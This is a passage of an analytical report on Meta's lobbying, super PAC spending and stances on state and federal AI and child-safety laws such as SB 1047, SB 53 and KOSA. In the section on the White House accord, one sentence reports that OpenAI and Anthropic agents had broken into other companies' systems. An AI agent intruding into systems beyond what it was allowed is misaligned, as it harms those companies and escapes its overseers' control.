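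The stricter versions divide the companies more clearly. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed app-store laws in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *App Stores Face Age Verification Task in Cleared California Bill* (2025). Meta has vocally supported a similar federal bill, the App Store Accountability Act, while Apple and Google have raised privacy objections to it, Benzinga reported. Meta has also supported state app-store laws, although it complains of a patchwork of state laws. This record does not fit a company that opposes technology regulation on principle, or one that always prefers federal rules to state ones.

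### What Meta asked for in return for a children's bill

Meta never said publicly what would have won its support for SB 1047. It was more forthcoming about the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill that would require social media companies to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, such as compulsive use. Meta helped stop KOSA from passing in 2024 and continued to oppose it in 2025.

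In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a package with Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of KOSA's sponsors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the package would have combined KOSA with age-verification requirements and preemption of some state AI laws. Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June. *Statement* (2026), by Fight for the Future, which opposes KOSA, pointed out that Meta had lobbied for the other two parts of the package.

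Three days later it emerged that Meta had gone further, proposing wording that would make online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for claims about the safety or privacy of under-18s online. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was Meta's condition for ending its opposition, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026). Meta faced thousands of such lawsuits at the time and, along with YouTube, had lost the first to reach trial.

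Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway said the provision was not blanket immunity and would not extinguish existing cases. She said it would set national standards in place of "plaintiffs' lawyers or patchwork state legislation". A representative of the trial lawyers' association, whose members bring these cases, said it could only be read as immunity for everyone. The proposed text covers "all claims", so the association's reading seems more accurate, at least for future suits under state law. Blackburn's office said it had not seen the wording and would never consider it.

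The report of a bargain rests on one anonymous source, but Reuters saw the text, and Otway defended the provision rather than disowning it. This is the strongest evidence in these cases that Meta cares about liability apart from any concern for openness. Someone who believed in openness might well want Congress to override state rules on AI models, but protection from lawsuits about Instagram does nothing for open weights.

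In August Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products to settle child-safety claims by US states. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) reported that a Meta official then said legislation would have been better, because it "can immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". A company that has to change its products anyway has good reason to want this, so it doesn't follow that Meta had come to think the rules were right.

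### Federal preemption

Meta's support for preemption does little to set it apart. OpenAI also asked for federal rules in place of state ones during the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, and it had no open-weight strategy to defend during the SB 1047 fight. The companies would differ in which federal rule they would accept in exchange, but Congress hasn't yet forced them to choose.

No federal statute displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the attempts so far:

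- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

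The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker law that mainly requires notice, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in July and the House sent to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that deploy models. But in November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, proposed making the federal law a national minimum, so that states such as California could keep more protective laws. Her party takes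 control of the House in January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give a developer of open models much of what it could want, while leaving states free to regulate chatbots for children. The White House package offered more to a company worried about its social media business, and Meta changed its position on KOSA to get it. This may suggest that Meta was more concerned with its social media business than with open models, although it may have backed whichever bill seemed more likely to pass. In early June, Axios thought the White House package had the better chance.

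Meta's response to a Senate draft from September would reveal more about its motives. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combines preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That power matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. A company devoted to openness ought to prefer SB 53 and the RAISE Act to the draft, even if that means dealing with a patchwork of state laws, while a company that mainly wanted one regulator and fewer lawsuits might accept the draft.

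### The White House accord

Meta has been more willing to accept safety rules that nobody can enforce. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta attended a White House meeting in August 2026 about a voluntary process for vetting models before release, and that the government did not plan to publish the details of that process. On 29 September, Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the one-page document's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

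The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and an internal team makes sure that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the company's AI controls work as intended, and an independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports.

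Much of this resembles SB 1047, which would also have required outside audits and safeguards against the same kinds of danger. But no one outside the company would have the power to act on a bad result. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the auditors would report to company boards, and he controls who sits on Meta's board.

The accord is also hard to apply to open-weight models. Sixteen days after signing it, Meta published Muse Spark Open, whose downloaded copies it cannot monitor. If a statute had contained the accord's sentence about deployment, Meta's lawyers would surely have asked whether it covered those copies, but because the accord is voluntary, Meta could leave the question open.

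So Meta was willing to promise audits and monitoring when the promise carried no legal penalty. This is weak evidence that liability was its main objection to the state bills, because a believer in openness could also have signed, knowing that the accord would not stop a release. Refusing to sign would also have been hard, since OpenAI and Anthropic had just reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the president wanted a deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, signed the same accord as Zuckerberg and called it only "a start".

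### Which feature of a bill predicts Meta's opposition

Meta's own position is clear in only a few cases. It opposed SB 1047 and, for years, KOSA, while it spoke favorably of SB 53 and backed the app-store bills. Both bills it opposed would have given someone new grounds to sue Meta. SB 53 added little legal risk, and the app-store bills put most of the duties on other companies. AB 1064 also fits this pattern, if Meta opposed it. Meta's opposition did not depend on a bill burdening open weights, since KOSA did not, or on it threatening Meta's social media business, since SB 1047 did not.

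Exposure to liability therefore predicts Meta's behaviour best, but almost any enforceable law exposes a company to liability, so the pattern partly means that Meta opposes laws that could hurt it. Another possible explanation is that Meta fought KOSA to protect Instagram and SB 1047 to protect Llama.

The public record may also be misleading, and if so, it probably understates Meta's opposition. Companies have reason to announce their support for popular bills and leave opposition to their trade associations. On KOSA, Meta publicly argued for national standards while privately requesting immunity, which outsiders learned only because someone showed Reuters the wording. Meta may also have been much more critical of SB 53 and the RAISE Act when speaking to Newsom's or Hochul's staff than its press statements or silence suggested.

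The ideal test of Meta's motives would be a state bill that restricts open weights without exposing Meta to lawsuits or affecting its apps, but no state has proposed one. Zuckerberg opposes the closest equivalent, the proposal to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Fear of liability can't explain his opposition, so at least one of the other two motives must contribute to it.

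## Meta's lobbying and election spending in the states

Meta often won't say where it stands on a state bill, but disclosure laws require it to report much of its political spending, which gives some idea of its priorities. The amount Meta announces can differ from the amount it gives a political committee, the amount the committee spends and the amount Meta gets back. For example, Meta put $65 million into committees for the 2026 state elections and took back $25 million of it before election day.

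### Lobbying in the year of SB 1047

A company that lobbies in California files a quarterly report with the total it spent and a list of the bills it worked on. The state does not require the company to divide the total among the bills, and the company has no reason to volunteer that breakdown. Any breakdown would involve guesswork, since a lobbyist can raise several bills in one meeting.

California Target Book, a political data service, reproduces Meta's lobbying reports for the first nine months of 2024. Meta listed 29 bills in the first quarter, 34 in the second and 30 in the third, including SB 1047 each time. Meta was therefore working on the bill by the end of March, within two months of Wiener introducing it and well before Sherman's letter in June. The reports don't show how hard Meta worked on SB 1047, which appears only as a number among bills on children's social media feeds,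 election deepfakes and payments to news publishers. They also omit the legislative session, as California Target Book's *SB 892* warns, although legislators reuse bill numbers.

Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its state lobbying from July to September 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, according to CalMatters (2024). That equals about a minute of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate. It was also about 0.2% of the nearly $168 million that companies, unions and non-profits together spent that quarter, by a separate count from CalMatters (2024).

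Google also opposed SB 1047, but most of the $10.7 million it spent that quarter went toward fighting other bills. It gave $9.75 million to two associations, which bought advertisements against bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work against his own bill "was not a tidal wave of activity" and happened mostly online. Meta also had a stake in the news bills, having threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram if it had to pay, so its $366,000 was not all for SB 1047 either.

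Payments to outside lobbying firms give a slightly better indication of what Meta spent on one bill. From April to June 2024, Meta paid the firm Public Policy Advocates $52,083 for work on SB 976, a bill to limit addictive feeds for children, and on privacy regulations. The next quarter, the firm added SB 1047 to its list, and its fee fell to $31,250. Another firm, Axiom Advisors, received $74,000 from Meta in the first quarter and reported working on only three bills, all concerning children. The comparison is skewed because California Target Book groups these payments under SB 976 and would miss a firm that Meta hired for SB 1047 alone. But it shows that Meta was paying for specialised help with children's bills during the fight over SB 1047.

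These sums exclude what trade associations spent from their members' dues. On its political engagement page, Meta lists TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA, the AI Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce among its memberships. It also lists Engine, the start-up group that objected to SB 1047, among the organisations it worked with in 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the full cost of Meta's opposition to a bill.

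### A much larger effort in 2025

Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it started in 2010, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Its average quarterly spending that year was about three times what it spent in the quarter when SB 1047 was decided.

OpenAI spent a little over $155,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, and Anthropic a little over $200,000. Both had as much at stake as Meta in SB 53, the main frontier safety bill that year, and arguably more, because their businesses depend on frontier models. Yet Meta spent about 30 times as much as OpenAI. Some of that gap reflects Meta's longer history in Sacramento, since OpenAI began lobbying there only in 2024. But Google, which also has social and advertising businesses that legislators can regulate,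 spent more than $3.5 million. The most likely explanation is that most of Meta's lobbying money went to subjects that hardly concern OpenAI or Anthropic.

Meta spent more on political contributions in California than on lobbying. In 2025, it gave more than $25 million to 44 political committees. Of that, $20 million went to a new committee of Meta's own and $5 million went to California Leads, which also received $5 million from Google. The rest went in smaller amounts to other recipients, including $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties.

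Meta made another 34 payments, worth $1.245 million, to non-profits at the request of officials, including Newsom. Californians call these behested payments. Newsom's spokesman told CalMatters that such gifts to charities do not influence the governor's decisions. Whether or not that's right, their purpose can only be general goodwill, because a gift to a charity of the governor's choosing can't be aimed at a particular clause of a bill.

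### How $65 million moved through four committees

A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on advertisements for or against a candidate, provided it does not coordinate with the campaign. Meta set up its first state-level super PAC in the summer of 2025 and named it Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, so that the first four initials spell Meta. CalMatters reports that Meta transferred $20 million to the committee in July, a month before the public launch. According to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, the committee would support candidates who favour AI and oppose strict regulation of it.

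The American Technology Excellence Project followed in September 2025 to do the same in other states. Meta spokeswoman Rachel Holland told Axios that the company was investing "tens of millions" in it, and the sum turned out to be $45 million. She gave it three priorities:

- promoting and defending American technology companies and American leadership in technology;
- advocating for progress in AI;
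- putting parents in charge of how their children use online apps and AI.

The first two are broad enough to cover almost anything Meta might want. The third is more specific than it sounds, because it matches the app-store age checks that Meta has backed in several states and lists among its policy priorities.

Republican strategist Brian Baker runs the committee with a Democratic consulting firm, Hilltop Public Solutions. Zuckerberg had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans, according to Quartz (2025). In his launch statement, Baker said the country needed state legislators who would not cede its technological future to "global adversaries". Meta also uses this argument for open models, though Baker did not mention them.

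Two more committees appeared by early 2026. Forge the Future Project backs Republicans and began in Texas, while Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats and began in Illinois. Having a separate committee for each party lets Meta support conservatives in Republican primaries and liberals in Democratic ones without the ads for either naming a group that also funds the other party.

The American Technology Excellence Project funds two of the other three committees, so its $45 million already includes their money. Adding up the receipts of all four would count that money twice. The $65 million total counts it once, as the sum of the project's $45 million and the fourth committee's $20 million.

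| Committee | From Meta | Refunded in 2026 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| Forge the Future Project | Paid through the American Technology Excellence Project | | Included above |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Paid through the American Technology Excellence Project | | Included above |
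| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

The last column is what Meta left with the committees, which need not be what they spent.

California Leads is separate from all four. At the end of 2025, its only donors were Meta, Google and the venture capital firm SV Angel. Meta's first $5 million to it was in addition to the $65 million. California Leads later spent $17 million on legislative races, more than it had raised by the end of 2025, so its donors must have given more in 2026. If some of that came from Meta's own California committee, adding the two committees' spending together would again count the same money twice.

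### Leading the Future is somebody else's money

Many articles about "AI super PACs" are mostly about Leading the Future, a different group that also started in August 2025 and gets its money from investors and executives elsewhere in the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Andreessen was on Meta's board when the company fought SB 1047, which links the two efforts, but Meta is not a reported donor to Leading the Future.

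Leading the Future works mainly on races for Congress and wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public First's donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money does not go into elections. Stan cites one tracker's count that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That total excludes Meta's committees, which support candidates for state office.

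By comparison, Leading the Future's biggest fight was against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him when he ran for Congress in June 2026. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A group that wanted to discourage frontier safety laws would target a legislator who wrote one, as a warning to others.

Meta's committees have no equivalent target, but they had little chance to choose one. Bores and Wiener, who wrote the two best-known state safety bills, were both running for federal office, which put them outside the committees' reach. The lack of a campaign against either is therefore weaker evidence about Meta's priorities than it would have been if both had been seeking re-election to their state seats.

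### Candidates and advertisements

A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on the March 2026 Texas primaries for state offices, including legislative seats and comptroller, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas had a growing dispute over data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and water, but no bill like SB 1047 for Meta to stop. Meta owns data-centre campuses in the state, and the leaders of both legislative chambers had put data centres on their list of subjects for the 2027 session.

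The comptroller collects taxes and certifies which data centres qualify for an exemption from the state's sales tax, so a company buying expensive chips for its data centres has good reason to care who holds the office. The comptroller has no say over how anyone trains or releases a model, which makes the office an odd choice for a donor worried about AI safety laws.

Texas fits a wider pattern. Meta's committees backed both Democrats and Republicans in the primaries, particularly in states considering AI bills or moratoriums on data centres, according to a New York Times report relayed by Anastasakos (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. The same legislature often considers both subjects, so the choice of state does not by itself show which one the spending was aimed at.

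In California, Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, ran for an Assembly seat in Orange and Los Angeles counties with the state Democratic Party's endorsement. Interest groups spent $9.2 million between 9 April and the June primary attacking her and promoting another Democrat, the city councilman Mark Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000.

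It's hard to find an AI safety motive in these donations. Airbnb, Google and Larsen do not share a position on open weights, and a union organiser from the hotel industry has more obvious reasons to oppose Airbnb than Llama. The donors all preferred a business-friendly Democrat to one with close ties to unions. Meta had also given the state party $150,000 the previous August, before helping to beat the party's candidate.

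Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million in support of Xavier Becerra, who became the Democratic nominee for governor. Becerra was not an obvious ally, since as California's attorney general he went to court in 2019 to make Facebook hand over documents in a privacy investigation. But the governorship matters a great deal to Meta because Newsom's vetoes stopped both SB 1047 and AB 1064, so the company has reason to support a front-runner whatever his views.

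Voters who saw the advertisements may not have learned what the donors wanted. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements from AI-linked committees in congressional races did not mention AI. One from Leading the Future's Republican arm called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to investing in technology to beat China. Avoiding the subject was sensible, because polls showed that most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby.

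If Meta's committees never ran an advertisement about open models, that would be weak evidence that their spending had nothing to do with open models. Hardly any voters choose a state legislator for their views on model weights, so a campaign consultant wouldn't recommend such an advertisement even to a donor who cared only about that issue.

Meta's statements to politicians and journalists are more useful, because Meta had no reason to hide an interest in openness from them. Neither Holland's three priorities nor the launch statements from Baker and Meta's vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, mention open models. The AI paragraph of Meta's policy priorities doesn't mention them either. In it, Meta stresses the hundreds of billions of dollars it is investing and asks for "pro-innovation regulation". Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay shows that Meta was willing to discuss open models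 publicly, but the company didn't present its election spending as a way to defend them.

### The refunds

The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to Meta in two payments in July and August 2026, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. Anastasakos writes that a Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain further.

Meta hardly needed the cash, since $25 million is about an hour's revenue. It more likely decided that the money would do little good in the general election, or might do harm. In many state districts one party is so dominant that the primary decides the winner, and most primaries were over by August.

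AI had also become an unpopular cause. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Other donors with quite different interests pulled back at around the same time, so Meta's refunds are poor evidence that its goals in the states had changed.

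The California committee gave back 15% of its money and the national one gave back 49%. So Meta cut its commitment to the rest of the country by about half but left in place most of the money it had set aside for its home state. This may be because California's legislature passes more technology laws than most and a governor's race was still to come. It may also be partly because the California committee had already spent a larger share of its money by August.

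The refunds also show that at least $22 million of the national committee's $45 million was still unspent in the summer, after the primaries in which Meta's money could have made the most difference. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Meta seems to have raised and announced the money before looking for places to spend it.

### What happened in November

Wolffe reports that almost all the candidates supported by California's new technology-funded committees won. At least nine of the Democrats going to the legislature, including Pulido, had this kind of business backing. California Leads spent its $17 million mostly on moderate Democrats running against more left-wing ones. Grow California, which is funded by Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million for the same purpose. Together, the two committees accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's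 legislative races.

A committee can build a good record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, so this record doesn't prove that the money worked. Briceño's race is better evidence. Her internal polls showed her well ahead of Pulido before the spending began, and she blames the money for his advancing from the primary. A losing candidate has a motive to say this, and nobody else has published those polls, but $9.2 million is a very large sum for an Assembly race, and Pulido himself raised only a fraction of it.

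Leading the Future did worse on the same night. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. In California, the donors had mostly chosen between Democrats, which protected them from the national swing toward Democrats.

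Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. If Meta was trying to protect its data centre construction, electing friendly legislators may help less than it hoped, because they will have seen those results.

### What the choice of targets reveals

Meta's political spending in the states rose after 2024, the year SB 1047 threatened open weights most directly. This suggests that open weights were not its main concern there. In the decisive quarter of the fight over SB 1047, Meta spent $366,000 on all its California lobbying. A year later, when the main bill was SB 53, which hardly touched open weights, the company was spending at a record rate on lobbying and had put $20 million into a California super PAC.

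This timing has other explanations. Companies may have learned from the 2024 elections, when a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. SB 1047 may also have alarmed Meta enough that it decided to prevent the next such bill instead of fighting it, and elections take time to influence, so the spending would come later. And Meta could oppose SB 1047 without spending much, because OpenAI, Google and several members of Congress also opposed it. Given these explanations, the timing only modestly favours a broader motive over openness. But if Meta had been spending to protect Llama, it would probably have said so somewhere.

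Meta's partnership with Google in California Leads also suggests that Meta's spending serves broader interests than open release. Google keeps its leading models closed and competes with Meta for advertisers, so it would not help pay to defend open release. The two companies would agree about taxes, data centres, privacy and the cost of regulation in general.

Of the narrower aims, protecting data centres best explains Meta's spending in Texas, where it had campuses and wanted to help elect a tax official. It would also explain why the committees focused on states considering moratoriums. A year's delay to a large site could cost Meta far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53. Of the motives people usually suggest for Meta's opposition to SB 1047, this interest is closest to avoiding regulatory costs, but the fit is imperfect because a company that wanted to publish ever larger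 open models would also need the data centres.

Child safety is the only specific policy among the national committee's stated priorities, and Meta had a great deal of money at risk over it. In March 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $375 million, one day before the company lost the first Los Angeles trial, according to *Paying for Power*, an article by Adu, a policy intern at the reform group Issue One. That order alone was nearly six times the whole election fund. Meta founded the committees six months before the verdicts, so the verdicts did not prompt them, but the lawsuits were already pending. Meta's spending in Texas fits less well with a child-safety motive, because the state had passed an app-store law in 2025 and Meta had less to gain there on the subject.

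Opposition to frontier safety laws appears to be the weakest explanation for Meta's election spending, at least as a separate aim. Such a law was not the deciding issue in any known Meta-backed race. Meta may still have hoped to deter these bills in general, along with the other state AI rules it calls a patchwork.

### Access, allies and fear

One objection is that political money buys a hearing on any issue that comes up, so nobody can trace it to a particular motive. Meta says it supports candidates whose positions match its policy views and "business interests", and that it never contributes expecting something in return.

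Some of Meta's giving looks like an effort to maintain access to officials, as the objection predicts. Its federal PAC, which is separate from the super PACs, gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026. According to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, 46% went to Democrats and 52% to Republicans, and the typical member got between $2,000 and $7,000. The cheques to 20 California incumbents and the gifts to officials' favourite charities fit the same pattern. Because Meta spread small sums across people who already held office, its choice of recipients is almost no evidence of which bills it cares about.

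The super PAC money is for more than access, because a donor doesn't need to spend $9.2 million to meet with an assemblyman. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI-linked committees spend on candidates who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, emphasized fear more, and thought legislators of every kind would listen to an industry that had spent heavily once and could do so again.

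Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar point about California. She told CalMatters that even legislators who get no money from Meta see how much it has to spend and worry that the money could be used against them in a future election. If she's right, announcing a committee's funding influences legislators before the committee spends anything. That would help explain why Meta publicised such a large sum and could later take back so much of it.

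These accounts leave Meta's motive partly open. A legislator who shares Meta's views will vote on data centres, children's apps, taxes and AI safety over several years, and one who fears Meta will be careful about all of them. Meta could want any of those votes, so the objection is right that no contribution can be matched to a single bill, and certainly not to SB 1047, which had failed ten months before the first super PAC money moved.

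Meta's spending pattern is still some evidence of its motives. A donor that cares about one issue usually punishes someone for their record on it, as Leading the Future did with Bores. Meta spread its money across both parties, several states and at least one office with no power over AI models, and it shared the cost with a closed-model rival. A very large company behaves this way when many kinds of state law could cost it money. Someone at Meta may still have cared deeply about open weights in 2024, but by 2026 that concern accounted for at most a small part of the company's spending in the states.
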